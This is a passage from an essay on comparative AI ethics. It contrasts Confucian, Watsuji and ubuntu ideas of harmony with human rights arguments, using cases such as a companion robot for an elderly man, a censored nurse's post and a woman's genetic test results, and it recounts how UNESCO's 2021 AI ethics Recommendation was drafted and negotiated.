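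Harmony also depends on what people do after a quarrel, and Bell and Metz think Confucians could learn forgiveness from ubuntu. Their example is South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which gave amnesty to people who fully disclosed their political crimes under apartheid. They believe ubuntu was the main reason so many South Africans accepted the amnesty. The research Yilma cites on the commission does not rule that out, because the public may have had reasons that the commissioners did not.

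### Family, strangers and the wider community

Confucians and Africans agree on "family first". Bell and Metz read both Confucius and Mencius as suggesting that care for elderly parents comes before even public duties when the two conflict. By contrast, in *Prince Shotoku and the Japanese Seventeen-Article Constitution*, Article 15 instructs ministers to turn from what is private to what is public, because private motives breed resentment and resentment destroys harmony. The article is meant for officials, not sons, but an official with elderly parents could face both demands.

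Ubuntu philosophers emphasize generosity to strangers more than Confucian philosophers do. Traditional African villages would often give visitors the best food, even if the family went without it, and Bell and Metz find that hard to justify on conventional Confucian grounds. Mencius does say that anyone would want to save a child about to fall into a well, but his example concerns an emergency rather than ordinary hospitality. This difference in philosophical emphasis doesn't show that strangers are safer in Johannesburg than in Shanghai, given the attacks on African migrants in South Africa.

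The community may also extend beyond living people. Metz finds that both Chinese and African thinkers tend to include nature in harmony. In *Confucianism and African Philosophy*, he observes that God, the afterlife and the prospect of becoming an ancestor matter much more in African thought.

Watsuji approached nature through the idea of *fūdo*, translated as "climate" or "milieu". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that people feel and respond to the cold together, with houses, clothes and ways of farming. Their tools are therefore part of the setting that makes them who they are. This gives technology an important place in human life but doesn't make any machine a member of the community. Neither the Confucian classics nor the saying about persons settles whether a robot could be a member, so modern authors have to argue that it could.

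### A companion robot for an old man

Suppose an 82-year-old widower lives alone. His son and daughter have moved away, and the city offers to pay for a companion robot that will chat with him, remind him to take his pills and send his children a daily report. When his son and daughter ask him about it, he says, "If it makes things easier for you."

An official who starts from the father's autonomy would want to know whether he had agreed. She would speak to him without his children, explain what the robot records and that it may not feel anything, and make sure he could switch it off or send it back. If he then agreed, she would have no further objection, even if he came to prefer the robot to his card club. Bell and Metz say that a Kantian liberal sees no moral difference between someone with rich social ties and someone who seeks the good in technology, so long as both respect other people's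 rights. Confucians and followers of ubuntu do see a difference.

A Confucian would first ask what the son and daughter will still do for their father themselves. Confucius thought that keeping parents fed was not enough, and Metz lists compassion and a willingness to give up some of one's own interests among the things children owe. China, Taiwan and Singapore legally require children to support elderly parents financially. Paying for a robot might count toward such a duty, but it would not make someone a good son. The Confucian might therefore accept the robot if the children kept visiting and calling.

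What the robot does matters too. Metz mentions reports that Chinese families seldom say "I love you", and wonders whether they value the feeling but express it through actions. If they do, a robot that speaks fondly to the father while taking over the children's errands gives him words he never needed and replaces the way his children showed their love.

Confucians would disagree about how much company an older man needs. If older people keep growing morally only while they stay involved with others, a robot that makes it easier to stay indoors harms him. But Sun (2022), in *Harmony and Solitude*, criticizes Metz's theory from a Confucian standpoint for leaving out solitary self-cultivation. By that reasoning, a man who spends his evenings alone with his books may not need more company.

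Someone following Watsuji would ask how the robot will affect the trust between the father and his children, since Watsuji made trust fundamental to close relationships. The daily report most obviously endangers that trust. If the father doesn't know what is in it, or his daughter reads it and stops asking him how he is, their relationship weakens. The robot would be more welcome if his grandchildren could use it to talk to him, as the absent pupil used Ishiguro's robot at school.

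His answer also sounds much like *doh*. A care worker with the manner of Konishi's more assertive nurses would gently encourage him to say more, then tell the children if he dreaded the robot. Others who value *wa* would gratefully accept his answer as a kindness. Enthusiasts for *kyōsei* might go further and welcome the robot as a companion in its own right, but Watsuji's account of milieu does not require that.

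A follower of ubuntu would ask who has taken part in the discussion, and would expect it to include cousins, nephews and neighbors as well as the two children. *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective* (van Norren, 2022) suggests that AI in the care of old people may be more controversial in Africa than elsewhere, because elders deserve the utmost respect and caring for them builds moral personhood. A robot that did all the caring would deprive a grandson of the chance to become a better person. But van Norren adds that AI may help, since ubuntu favors care by the home and the community. The robot might be acceptable if it let the old man stay among his relatives and they kept coming to see him.

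They should also come to talk with him, not just to check on him. Metz recounts a study of a convent where the German nuns knitted or sewed in their free time and the African nuns chatted, and each group thought the other morally lacking. A single convent is weak evidence about Germans or Africans in general, but the story illustrates valuing conversation for its own sake. A machine may be able to provide conversation if the only purpose is to treat loneliness. But if conversation is part of living together, the relatives also lose something when a machine takes their place, including any advice the old man had for them.

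Followers of ubuntu already disagree about privacy within a family, so they would disagree about whether the family should read the daily report. But van Norren thinks ubuntu also calls for stronger protection of a group's privacy, so even those who would let the family read the report could want to keep it from the city and the manufacturer.

So far, all the approaches could lead to much the same arrangement of a robot, regular visits and an off switch. They differ when the father gives a firm answer that everybody else opposes. If he refuses the robot, only a follower of Article 10 would expect him to give in because he is outnumbered. Respect for his autonomy means that his refusal stands. A family that decides by consensus can't go ahead without him, though his relatives may keep trying to persuade him. In a traditional Confucian family he is the senior party, so his children may remonstrate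 but should not overrule him. Hierarchy usually worries liberals, but here it protects the person they want to protect, though he may lose that protection if somebody decides that he is no longer wise enough to lead.

Now suppose he is the only one who wants the robot. The autonomy view would let him have it. Confucian children would probably let him have it too, and would still owe him their visits. A follower of Article 10 would again expect him to give way. Consensus gives each family member a veto, so one disapproving cousin can keep the robot out of his home, even though his own veto protects him from what the others want to do to him.

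The city's role would also be controversial. Metz describes both Confucian and African political thought as "perfectionist", meaning that government should help people live and relate to each other well, not only protect their freedom to choose. A perfectionist city could offer the robot only to families who promised to visit, or spend the money on a human visitor instead. An official concerned only with autonomy would hesitate to make the father's access to a robot depend on how his son behaves.

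### What a single word would hide

All three traditions hold that harmony requires more than peace. A father who never quarrels with his children because they never speak is not in harmony with them by any of their definitions. Confucians, readers of Watsuji and followers of ubuntu would all keep asking about his relationships even after learning that he had consented and felt well. All three traditions can also object to a false harmony in which one person does all the adjusting, although Article 10 offers that person little help.

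People who promote these ideas often claim more agreement than this. IPP Media (2024), introducing a discussion of Chinese harmony and ubuntu, reports that philosophers find equality to be a major part of both. That fits ubuntu much better than the Confucian tradition, whose defenders have worked hard to explain its inequalities. Quartz's *The case for uniting the East and West to build ethical AI* groups ubuntu with Buddhism and Shinto, and settles on values that everyone can share, such as honesty, compassion and altruism. Kantians can share these values too, so the list doesn't help settle who should decide whether the old man gets a robot.

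Metz, in *Communication Strategies in the Light of Indigenous African and Chinese Values*, warns that people who don't know how African and Chinese ideas of harmony differ may communicate badly. A global text that only required care robots to "promote harmony" would carry the same risk. To comply, one ministry could have the robots defer to the senior member of the family, another could have them go along with the majority, and a third could have them keep everyone talking until they all agreed. The governments could sign the same text and discover their disagreement only when an old man refused care.

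## When harmony and human rights conflict, which should give way?

A government may appeal to harmony to explain why a right does not apply in its country. Suppose a nurse writes online that her hospital's diagnostic software keeps missing tumors, and the city's AI moderation system deletes the post because it could alarm people. Foreign critics object, and a minister replies that people in his country value harmony more than free speech. He is relying on an argument for cultural exemption:

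1. Cultures rank values differently, and this one puts harmony above speech and privacy.
2. A culture's ranking has authority within that culture.
3. So outside standards on speech and privacy do not bind there.

The first premise is about what people value, and evidence could disprove it. The second is a moral claim, and on its most obvious reading it is relativism. Neither premise is about AI, and Asian governments were making the same argument decades before the minister used it to defend software.

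### The "Asian values" debate

In the early 1990s several governments, notably Singapore and China, argued that Asia had its own values and therefore its own understanding of human rights. Xiaorong Li (not Chenyang Li) sets out their position in *"Asian Values" and the Universality of Human Rights* (1998). These governments held that rights are specific to cultures, that the community comes before the individual, that social and economic rights come before civil and political ones, and that human rights are largely a country's own affair. A Chinese White Paper of 1991 stated that countries "differ in their understanding and practice of human rights" because their histories, cultures and economies differ.

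The argument reached its largest audience at the World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna in 1993. Sen (1997), in *Human Rights and Asian Values*, recalls that Singapore's foreign minister warned against using universalism to "deny or mask the reality of diversity". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman went further and said that "individuals must put the state's rights before their own". According to Nickel (2020), in *Human Rights*, these governments wanted to play down political freedoms, democratic participation and, in some cases, women's rights, rather than abolish all human rights. They also wanted Western critics to leave them alone. The conference declared that all human rights are universal and that countries should not pick and choose among them.

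The first premise is partly true. The Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996) observes that governments seldom defend slavery or arbitrary killing on cultural grounds. Cultures do differ on other rights, but often they accept the same right and give it a different priority. Buljan (2025) finds a deeper difference, because human rights are based on a view of people as autonomous, rational individuals, while Confucians understand people through their relationships.

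Showing that a whole continent ranks order above freedom is much harder. Sen points out that Emperor Ashoka, who ruled most of India in the third century BC, had inscriptions carved across the country urging tolerance of every sect. When a disciple asked how to serve a prince, Confucius replied, "Tell him the truth even if it offends him." The West has not always put liberty first either. Aristotle valued freedom, but not for women or slaves, and Isaiah Berlin found no clear statement of individual liberty in the ancient world.

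Sen also retells a story that complicates governments' claims to Confucian support. The governor of She boasted of a man so honest that he had denounced his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius answered that among his people fathers and sons covered up for each other, and that this was integrity. The two supposed pillars of Asian values, loyalty to family and obedience to the state, can therefore conflict. Confucius's answer would also count against a government app for reporting one's relatives.

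The claim that economic rights come first rests mostly on an economic argument. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's former prime minister, defended authoritarian government partly because he thought it produced growth. Sen replies that statistical studies give no real support to that view. He adds that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press, because people there can report trouble, as the nurse tried to do, and push the government to act.

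### Who speaks for a culture?

Even if the first premise is true and most people in the minister's country put harmony first, he still needs a reason why his ranking should bind the nurse. She belongs to the same culture and ranked her patients' safety higher.

Xiaorong Li thinks the "Asian view" hides this problem by equating the community with the state and the state with the current regime. Anyone who criticizes the regime then seems to be attacking the whole community. But communities include unions, congregations and patients' groups, whose interests often conflict with the government's. According to HURIGHTS OSAKA's *Teaching Human Rights*, leaders of several Asian countries also opposed each other in the debate.

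In *The Asian Values Debate and the Moral Synthesis Goals of Comparative Philosophy*, Hansen (1997) imagines an argument between Lee and Chris Patten, the last British governor of Hong Kong. Patten says that Lee should not imprison people for criticizing him, and Lee complains that Patten is imposing Western values. Hansen then asks how Lee would fare against Wei Jingsheng, a Chinese dissident whom he could not accuse of being a foreigner. If Lee told Wei that the *Analects* contains no doctrine of human rights, Wei could reply "So what?", and Hansen sees no reason why Patten could not say the same.

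If Wei is wrong because his culture disagrees with him, as a committed relativist might say, then every reformer is wrong until they have won, including those who opposed foot-binding. It is also unclear how large a group must be to count as a culture, or which one the nurse should follow if her profession and her hometown disagree. *Defense of Cultural Relativism* lists objections like these and tries to rebut them. Even if its answers work, relativism can't support the minister's demand that foreigners leave his country alone, because that demand needs a rule that binds foreigners whatever their own cultures say about interfering.

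Hansen offers a better basis for the second premise. He reads Lee as asking Patten for something like a flattering excuse, an acceptance that Lee has reasoned well from norms that deserve respect. Hansen thinks a moral tradition can earn that respect if it has evolved, has succeeded and is reflective, meaning that people can judge its standards by further standards.

This request is reasonable, and a pluralist could grant it, but it weakens the minister's case. Such a ranking deserves respect because people have examined it and could have changed it. If software deletes their objections, nobody can tell whether they accept the ranking or have only stopped complaining. A government therefore can't use a culture's authority to silence the people who give it that authority. The Carnegie Council's *Does Culture Matter* (1998) similarly argues that every claim on behalf of a culture involves a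 claim about civil and political rights, and that what matters is whose understanding of Asian values people take seriously.

Some defenders of exemption appeal instead to the Western origin of human rights. Xiaorong Li calls this the genetic fallacy, since an idea may suit people who did not invent it. The same governments had willingly adopted capitalist markets, also Western in origin, and facial recognition no more originated in Confucianism than privacy did. She thinks nobody in the debate disputes that the idea of human rights began in the West. Subedi (2025), in *A Cross-Cultural Understanding of Human Rights in International Legal Discourse*, does question the orthodox history and credits non-Western civilizations as well, but the nurse's case does not depend on who is right.

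Xiaorong Li would test rights by whether they survive scrutiny in a conversation among people from different cultures. Such people already agree, for example, that slavery and genocide are wrong. But some people get a better hearing than others in such a conversation. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* warns that people from the global South are at a disadvantage in international forums, and that AI rules written without them could repeat the colonial practice of forcing one culture on another. That is a strong reason to change who takes part, but it does not give government officials a right to speak for ordinary citizens.

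### Deleting posts for the sake of harmony

The minister is invented, but the Chinese government has used harmony in much this way. Hu Jintao, then China's leader, promoted the "harmonious society" from 2004 onward. The doctrine's declared aims were sensible, and China Digital Times says it shifted attention from economic growth to income inequality and other threats to social stability. But the government also justified censorship as essential to building such a society, as the same outlet explains in *River crab*. Internet users began to say that a deleted post had "been harmonized", the expression Chenyang Li mentions. They also said it had been "river-crabbed", because the Chinese for "river crab" sounds almost the same as the word for harmony.

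*Harmony as language policy in China* (Wang, Juffermans and Du, 2015) traces the slogan back to the Confucian *he*. According to an earlier version of the study (Wang, 2012), the word had come to stand for the state's efforts to justify, maintain and enforce stability and order. Its political use was older than Hu's slogan. The Hoover Institution quotes a speech from October 1989, a few months after the Tiananmen crackdown, that called for "harmony" among people and between society and nature.

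The censors could find some support in the classics, because Yanzi valued correction partly for leaving the people with no desire to struggle. But a government that removes complaints hears only agreement, which Yanzi compared to seasoning water with water. Xiaorong Li thinks a Confucian who cared about community would find little of that ideal in a society that relied on censorship and detention.

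The political meaning of such words also matters for AI principles. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a study by the German China institute MERICS, warns that the mention of "human rights" in the eight principles of 2019 does not imply support for liberal democratic values. "Societal security", listed under harmony, implies putting collective well-being, as the Communist Party defines it, above individual freedoms. However, MERICS (2023) also finds genuine concern for AI ethics in China alongside mass surveillance and ethnic profiling. A Chinese engineer who writes about harmony may therefore mean the same thing by it as Chenyang Li does.

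### Wong on culture as an excuse

Pak-Hang Wong, who takes a Confucian approach to technology, is also wary of cultural arguments. Wong's *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020) describes two ways "malignant actors" can use culture to disregard ethical demands on AI. They can say that the local culture lacks a value, for instance that people there don't care about privacy, or that it upholds a conflicting value, for instance that people there approve of state intervention.

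The first excuse is often easy to check. The state newspaper Global Times (2025) reported that at a forum in Chongqing that year, the Chinese human rights scholar Xiao Junyong named privacy as a key concern about AI and complained of applications that collect and share people's locations and browsing histories. Neither one scholar nor an official who says that nobody there minds can speak for all of China. The second excuse is harder to answer, because people may well approve of state intervention. But they may also want privacy, and approving of a state health service doesn't mean they want the state to read their messages.

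The usual answer to both excuses is that human rights apply everywhere and that institutions exist to enforce them. Wong considers this answer incomplete. Human rights theorists have long taken cultural pluralism seriously, but advocates of human rights in AI governance have mostly neglected it. As a result, their approach may not transfer smoothly to "non-Western" countries, and they fail to explain what role culture should have, even if the right answer is "none". Without that explanation, they can only contradict the minister when he cites culture as an excuse.

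Wong proposes making cultural values part of the human rights approach, for philosophical and practical reasons. One practical reason is that local terms may persuade people better, as Miyashita thinks "respect" does in Japan. The philosophical task is to say what a culture may decide for itself. The proposal is more a research program than a rule for regulators, and Wong's later chapter, *Global Governance of AI, Cultural Values, and Human Rights* (2025), still ends with open questions.

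In *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, Coeckelbergh (2025) largely accepts Wong's criticism and adds that some cultures may give less weight to individual rights, not just interpret them differently. But Coeckelbergh insists that cultural difference "should not be used as an excuse", and looks to dialogue to avoid both imperialism and relativism. The paper also describes how rivalry distorts the discussion. The United States and the European Union talk about human rights while competing with China, and China emphasizes social stability and control. The foreign critics may therefore have poor motives for defending the nurse, but this doesn't affect whether the city should have deleted her post.

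### Rights without ethics, or ethics without rights?

Some people would avoid the dispute by using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, in place of ethics. Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, argues that this can't work, because the Declaration lists rights without explaining what to do when they conflict. Her example is diagnostic AI, which can help protect the right to life but needs large amounts of patients' data. If engineers can protect the data fully, there is no dilemma. If they can't, and patients are dying now, the Declaration supports both using the data and withholding it. A utilitarian would try to reduce overall harm, a Kantian would ask what privacy means for data that someone could trace back to a patient only with great effort, and a theorist of justice would look at who gains and who loses. They might still disagree,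 but each would have a way to reason about the conflict.

Canca is right about the Declaration, but human rights law includes more than its thirty articles. The Carnegie Council's *Human Rights Should be at the Heart of AI and Technology Governance* argues that AI ethicists debate fairness as if it were a new problem and ignore how courts have interpreted it in real cases. Judges have had to balance rights for decades. They use moral judgment to do this, which supports Canca's main point, but they also have precedents and must give reasons.

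Global Partners Digital, a group that works on human rights and technology, has the opposite worry, that talk of ethics will weaken rights. It set out its concerns in *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), while governments were still negotiating the text. By treating AI as a matter for "ethics", it argued, UNESCO suggested that existing human rights law was inadequate, and some governments would welcome the chance to avoid their obligations. The draft did say that nothing in it should breach that law. But it also referred to undefined ethical values, to "quality of life" and to "just" societies, which each state could interpret as it liked. (The adopted text addresses customs and rights in its paragraph 65.)

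Global Partners Digital also gave an example of a standard it thought was too weak. The draft called for a human to make the final decision in matters of life and death, but the group wanted this whenever AI seriously affected someone's rights, such as when a court sentences a convicted person.

These two criticisms are compatible. Canca wants ethical reasoning where one right conflicts with another, while Global Partners Digital fears that vague values will override a clear right. "Harmony" is as vague as "quality of life" unless somebody says whose harmony they mean. Harmony could help a country decide how much privacy to give up for better diagnoses. The nurse's case is different because patients' right to health supports her position, and the minister's only argument against her is public calm.

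### What human rights law already allows

The minister might answer that his country has a right to its culture, and in a sense it does. Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, explain that taking part in cultural life is itself a human right, under Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. Individuals can claim this right, and communities have a right to preserve their heritage and pass it on. If an AI company copied a people's ritual songs to train a music generator, their objection would be a human rights complaint. But cultural freedom has limits, and has to coexist with equality, non-discrimination and respect for dignity. It also belongs to the nurse as well as the minister, and she takes part in her culture when she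 criticizes it.

Kriebitz and colleagues also discuss "progressive realization", which means that poor countries may take longer to fulfill economic, social and cultural rights, such as access to health care. This answers part of the complaint from the 1990s, because a country that can't yet afford enough hospitals has not violated rights merely by being poor. Poverty doesn't excuse removing the nurse's post, though, since leaving it online would have cost nothing.

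Most other rights have limits too. Article 29 of the Universal Declaration states that everyone has duties to the community, "in which alone the free and full development of his personality is possible", a view close to those of Watsuji and Menkiti. It permits limits on rights if they are set out in law and serve the rights of others or the just requirements of morality, public order and the general welfare in a democratic society. The main treaty on civil and political rights, the International Covenant of 1966, adds that restrictions on speech must be necessary, and prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. A few prohibitions, such as those on torture and slavery, allow no exceptions.

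Many supposed conflicts disappear once people read rights together with these limits. A city can remove posts that incite attacks on a minority, and a health service can trace contacts in an epidemic if it collects no more data than it needs. Two countries can set different rules for medical data without either violating the right to privacy. Donnelly (2007), in *The Relative Universality of Human Rights*, argues that universal rights leave considerable room for national and cultural differences. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) treats human rights as a baseline on which communities can build.

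The minister will say that harmony is part of public order, a loose term that governments have stretched before. But under these rules he would have to name the law, show what harm the deletion prevented and explain why a milder measure would not have been enough, ideally to an independent judge. He couldn't do this for a truthful post about missed tumors, though he might for a false rumor that incited a crowd to attack the hospital's doctors.

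### Who may see a woman's test results?

Privacy is a harder case than speech because an appeal to community against privacy need not come from a government with something to hide. *Whose responsibility* reviews work by African scholars who object that global AI frameworks present privacy as universal, although it often comes from Western liberalism. In *The ethics of artificial intelligence through the lens of Ubuntu*, van Norren (2020) likewise doubts that human rights automatically cover African ethics, because Africans interpret rights and duties differently. In her account, ubuntu favors transparency to members of one's group, even about medical matters, but she also asks for stronger group privacy in *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective*.

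Suppose an AI system at a rural clinic finds that a woman probably carries a gene for a serious heart condition. If she wants her relatives to know, harmony and human rights don't conflict, because her right to privacy lets her decide who learns about her health. She can bring her cousins to the consultation. If the clinic refused to admit them because its software has room for only one "authorized contact", the fault would lie with the software, since her right to privacy doesn't require the clinic to exclude them.

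Suppose an insurance company asks for the village's records with the names removed. A law that protects only identifiable people might allow this, and the insurer could then raise its prices for everybody in the village. Van Norren's group privacy protects the villagers better than individual privacy does, as with the cameras used to assess a crowd's mood. The village could also govern such data jointly, as some writers in Afrika Techno Policy's post propose, without taking away anyone's existing rights.

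The woman's brothers have a stronger claim than the insurer, because they may carry the same gene and could die without treatment. If she refuses to tell them, her privacy conflicts with their health. Canca describes this kind of problem, and the permitted limits help with it. The clinic could urge the brothers to get tested without saying why, and a law might allow it to tell them more if that failed and the danger was grave. Countries could reasonably differ on when to allow this, and one influenced by ubuntu might let the clinic speak sooner.

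If the health ministry asks for the result by arguing that health is a communal matter in African culture, it is using van Norren's argument for a different purpose. Her principle is transparency to the members of a group. She also wants those who use AI to explain it to the group, so information should flow in both directions, as it would between relatives. A ministry that reads the villagers' files but keeps its own closed does not meet that standard.

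The remaining conflict is within the family. Suppose the woman has no brothers or children and nobody else's health is at risk. Her husband's parents still expect to hear the result because they believe families should not keep secrets, but she fears they will treat her as damaged. No interpretation of the limits removes this disagreement. Her in-laws are right under some interpretations of ubuntu, and they are not making excuses for a government.

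She should still be able to refuse. She can tell them later if she changes her mind, but she can't undo a disclosure. She also bears nearly all the risk, and if her husband could keep his own results private, the rule would treat them unequally. Metz's version of ubuntu offers a further reason to let her refuse. On that view people share a way of life willingly, so disclosing the result against her will would not give her in-laws the closeness they want. Menkiti's version supports her less, since she might seem to be failing in a duty to the family. A follower of Menkiti would have to give way here, and would lose something by doing so. The in-laws may keep asking her, and the clinic may encourage her to talk to them, but its software should not send them the result.

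## How do experts from many countries write one text on AI ethics?

A rule about who may see a patient's test results can be global only if governments with different traditions accept the same wording. In 1947, UNESCO asked thinkers from many countries about human rights. It later made the largest attempt to get governments to agree on a text about AI ethics. Its member states asked for the text in November 2019 and adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence two years later.

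A UNESCO recommendation is not legally binding. UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), a working paper for the drafters, explains that governments do not ratify it. UNESCO invites them to apply it in their own laws and to report on their progress, generally every four years. This makes it easier for a government to accept a sentence it dislikes, so it is difficult to tell how many governments support what they accepted.

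### The experts' draft

COMEST, UNESCO's standing commission of independent specialists on the ethics of science and technology, laid the groundwork. In its 2019 preliminary study, it examined how AI would affect UNESCO's own subjects of education, science, culture and communication, and separately considered peace, gender equality, sustainability and Africa. It also listed twelve general principles, which included human rights, autonomy, transparency and democracy but not harmony.

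In March 2020 UNESCO's Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, appointed the 24 members of the Expert Group. They elected Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a South African philosopher, as chair and Sang Wook Yi as rapporteur, with Constanza Gomez Mont, Irena Nesterova, Golestan (Sally) Radwan and Peter-Paul Verbeek as vice-chairs. Because of the pandemic, they worked online in working groups for six weeks. According to IAMCR's *Ethics of artificial intelligence*, a copy of UNESCO's account of the process, the coordinators were Ruttkamp-Bloem, Radwan, Verbeek, Robert Kroplewski, Julie Owono Assevini and Yi Zeng.

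The experts started from the working paper, which gave them a provisional outline, tables of principles from other documents, and three "foundational values": human rights, leaving no one behind, and protection of the environment. UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), which the group finished by 15 May, includes all three, along with others the experts added, such as human dignity, trustworthiness and "living in harmony", a name that was later dropped. UNESCO's staff evidently set much of the agenda but did not control it.

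Formally, the experts decided the content and structure of the draft, and member states would decide the final text. The two stages overlapped a little, because more than 40 observers from governments and intergovernmental bodies attended the experts' discussions in April and gave them written comments. Some governments were therefore influencing the text a year before they negotiated it.

### A summer of comments

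UNESCO then sought comments from around the world. Its *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (7 September 2020) reports that from June to August there were more than 800 responses to an online survey, more than 500 participants in regional meetings, and about 500 in deliberation workshops. Together they produced over 50,000 comments. United Nations agencies also sent a joint contribution, which the UN System Chief Executives Board's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group* describes.

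The experts began reviewing all this in mid-August and met for five days from 31 August, watched by more than 100 observers. Even split equally, the comments would have left each expert with over 2,000 to read in about three weeks. They must have depended heavily on other people's summaries, and those from the workshop organizers were not due until the end of August.

The draft's May preamble named several human rights treaties but omitted the two International Covenants of 1966. The September preamble included both, based the whole text on international law, and mentioned animal welfare for the first time. These look like gaps that outsiders would point out, though the experts could have spotted them too.

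The workshops came closest to consulting ordinary people. Algora Lab, an ethics laboratory at the Université de Montréal, coordinated them with the AI institute Mila. Mila's *Global consultation on AI ethics* announced funding from Québec's government. The organizers' account, *Le dialogue inclusif sur l’éthique de l’IA* (Noiseau, Lanteigne and colleagues, 2021), reports 611 participants from 54 countries, rather more than UNESCO does. In 37 small workshops, groups of eight to ten people spent two and three-quarter hours on a single theme. They considered an imagined use of AI and judged whether the draft's recommendations were sufficient, relevant and workable. The other 324 participants joined 11 larger, shorter sessions, which left less time for argument. Local facilitators ran the discussions in the participants' own language.

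Women made up 49 per cent of the participants, but 73 per cent had a university degree, and 65 per cent of those who answered a follow-up survey were between 18 and 34. People without an internet connection could not take part. Noiseau and colleagues reply that they wanted to collect good arguments, not to represent the world's population, which is a reasonable aim. But they also report that common positions emerged across cultural settings, most visibly where participants shared a level of education, a social class and a knowledge of AI. Young graduates in Dakar and Montréal may agree more with each other than with older generations in their own cities.

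Indigenous participants from several countries held their own session and were the harshest critics. They thought UNESCO was including them as tokens, late in the consultation, after the agenda and outcome had been fixed. Noiseau and colleagues partly concede the point. They know of no earlier UNESCO consultation on AI specifically with Indigenous peoples, and the experts had written the May version without asking for Indigenous peoples' views.

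### How the governments negotiated

Governments received the September draft and had until the end of 2020 to comment. Forty-eight member states and two observers did, and many of their comments included new wording. UNESCO's secretariat, its permanent staff, worked the comments into the text in January and February 2021. The draft that governments then negotiated therefore combined the experts' sentences, some governments' proposals and the staff's choices among them. It had four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas.

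UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) describes how delegates negotiated the text. In the first session, which lasted five days in April, they got through only about 25 of the 141 paragraphs and left several of those in brackets, which usually mark wording that states have not yet agreed on. Between 1 and 18 June, they met for 12 more days and dealt with over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. They had a little more than 40 hours for this, or about eight minutes per amendment. Since a few paragraphs took hours, many amendments must have taken far less.

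This pace was possible because of rules that the chairperson, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, had proposed in April. Delegates could discuss an amendment only if it was highly important to their country, concerned the substance of the text and kept the non-binding document effective. It could not repeat an old debate or merely improve the style. Without such rules, 70 delegations could have spent June on minor wording changes. But even a single word can be a matter of substance. Russia tried and failed to replace "gender diversity" with "gender equality". States also argued over whether to call AI systems "technological" or "socio-technological", and finally dropped the adjective.

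Only the plenary, the full meeting of member states, could make decisions. Delegates could try out compromises more safely in the working groups and the June consultations, because nothing they said there was final. In April a working group drew up a list of grounds on which AI should not discriminate, such as race, age and disability. The plenary did not approve it, but delegates returned to the list in June and accepted it.

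The disadvantage was that any government could reopen a settled point when the plenary met again at the end of June, and some did. Al Mulla allowed them to reopen only amendments they had already submitted. The plenary did not discuss the new amendments Russia brought on assessing the ethical impact of AI, or Iran's request, made after the deadline, for a reference to a 2005 agreement on the information society.

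Most progress came when delegates withdrew amendments that nobody else supported, or stopped insisting on them. When an amendment fails, the existing wording stays, so this practice gives a large advantage to whoever wrote the draft. For example, Iran and Russia wanted to remove the precedence of human rights from paragraph 65, and Russia also wanted to remove its mention of local customs and religious traditions. Other governments thought the paragraph struck a delicate balance between customs and human rights, and they kept it as it was.

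"Consensus" has an unusual meaning in these negotiations. UNESCO's rapporteur, Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia, several times reports that states rejected a proposal by consensus, although the state that proposed it plainly still wanted it. A lone objector at UNESCO usually had its objection noted in a sentence of the rapporteur's report, whereas one member of Wiredu's parliament without parties could block a policy. The report records that Russia and Iran found protection for whistleblowers meaningless under their own laws. Singapore warned that a general duty to share code or datasets might compromise privacy and cybersecurity. It also joined the United Kingdom in preferring the Universal Declaration's wording on privacy, which forbids only "arbitrary interference".

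These notes let a delegate show her minister at home that she objected. They also keep the Recommendation readable, since putting forty reservations in the text would have left little of it intact. But someone who reads only the Recommendation will see no sign of the disagreement and may assume that all governments agree with its wording on privacy or gender.

Some governments still won changes by persisting. Russia secured the phrase "on a voluntary basis". Other governments considered it obvious for a non-binding text, and then used it as a reason not to weaken the next paragraph. Iran obtained references to the United Nations Charter and, together with other countries, a mention of the 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development.

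The experts lost some arguments too. Their draft presented ethics as guidance where the law is unclear or slow. Some governments, like Global Partners Digital, feared that ethics might displace human rights law. The chair of the Expert Group said that nobody intended this, but governments still insisted on a clear hierarchy with human rights law at the top. They also deleted a stated hope that ethical standards would help in "harmonizing" AI law across the world. No government had given anyone a mandate for that, and some thought a variety of laws might be better.

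### Who was in the room?

Of UNESCO's 193 member states, about a quarter sent written comments, just over half (102) attended the formal sessions, and just over a third (70) took part in the June consultations, where most of the bargaining happened. All 193 then adopted the text by consensus, according to UNESCO's *Reflections on the Ethical use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). UNESCO (2023) dates the adoption to 23 November 2021, but the organization's account of the process gives the 24th. A government that said nothing may have been content with the text, or it may have had no official available for 12 days of online meetings about AI.

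The United States had produced more AI guidelines than any other country in both large reviews, but it was not a member of UNESCO at the time and attended as an observer. Most of the recorded objections came from Russia and Iran. Morocco is the only African country among the named objectors, and China is not among them. The Chinese and most African delegates may have liked the draft, or they may have made their points without asking for them to be recorded.

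The Expert Group was better balanced than the negotiations. In the Rathenau Instituut interview *Trustworthiness of AI is mainly a socio-technical concept*, Ruttkamp-Bloem says that there were four experts per region and that earlier guidelines had at most one African representative. Yilma counts six Africans among the 24. The two figures are probably consistent, since UNESCO groups North African countries such as Morocco with the Arab States. Either way, Africans had a much larger share in this group than in the guidelines that Jobin and colleagues collected. But six professionals from six countries cannot tell a drafting group what their continent thinks, and most people in each region may never have heard of the exercise.

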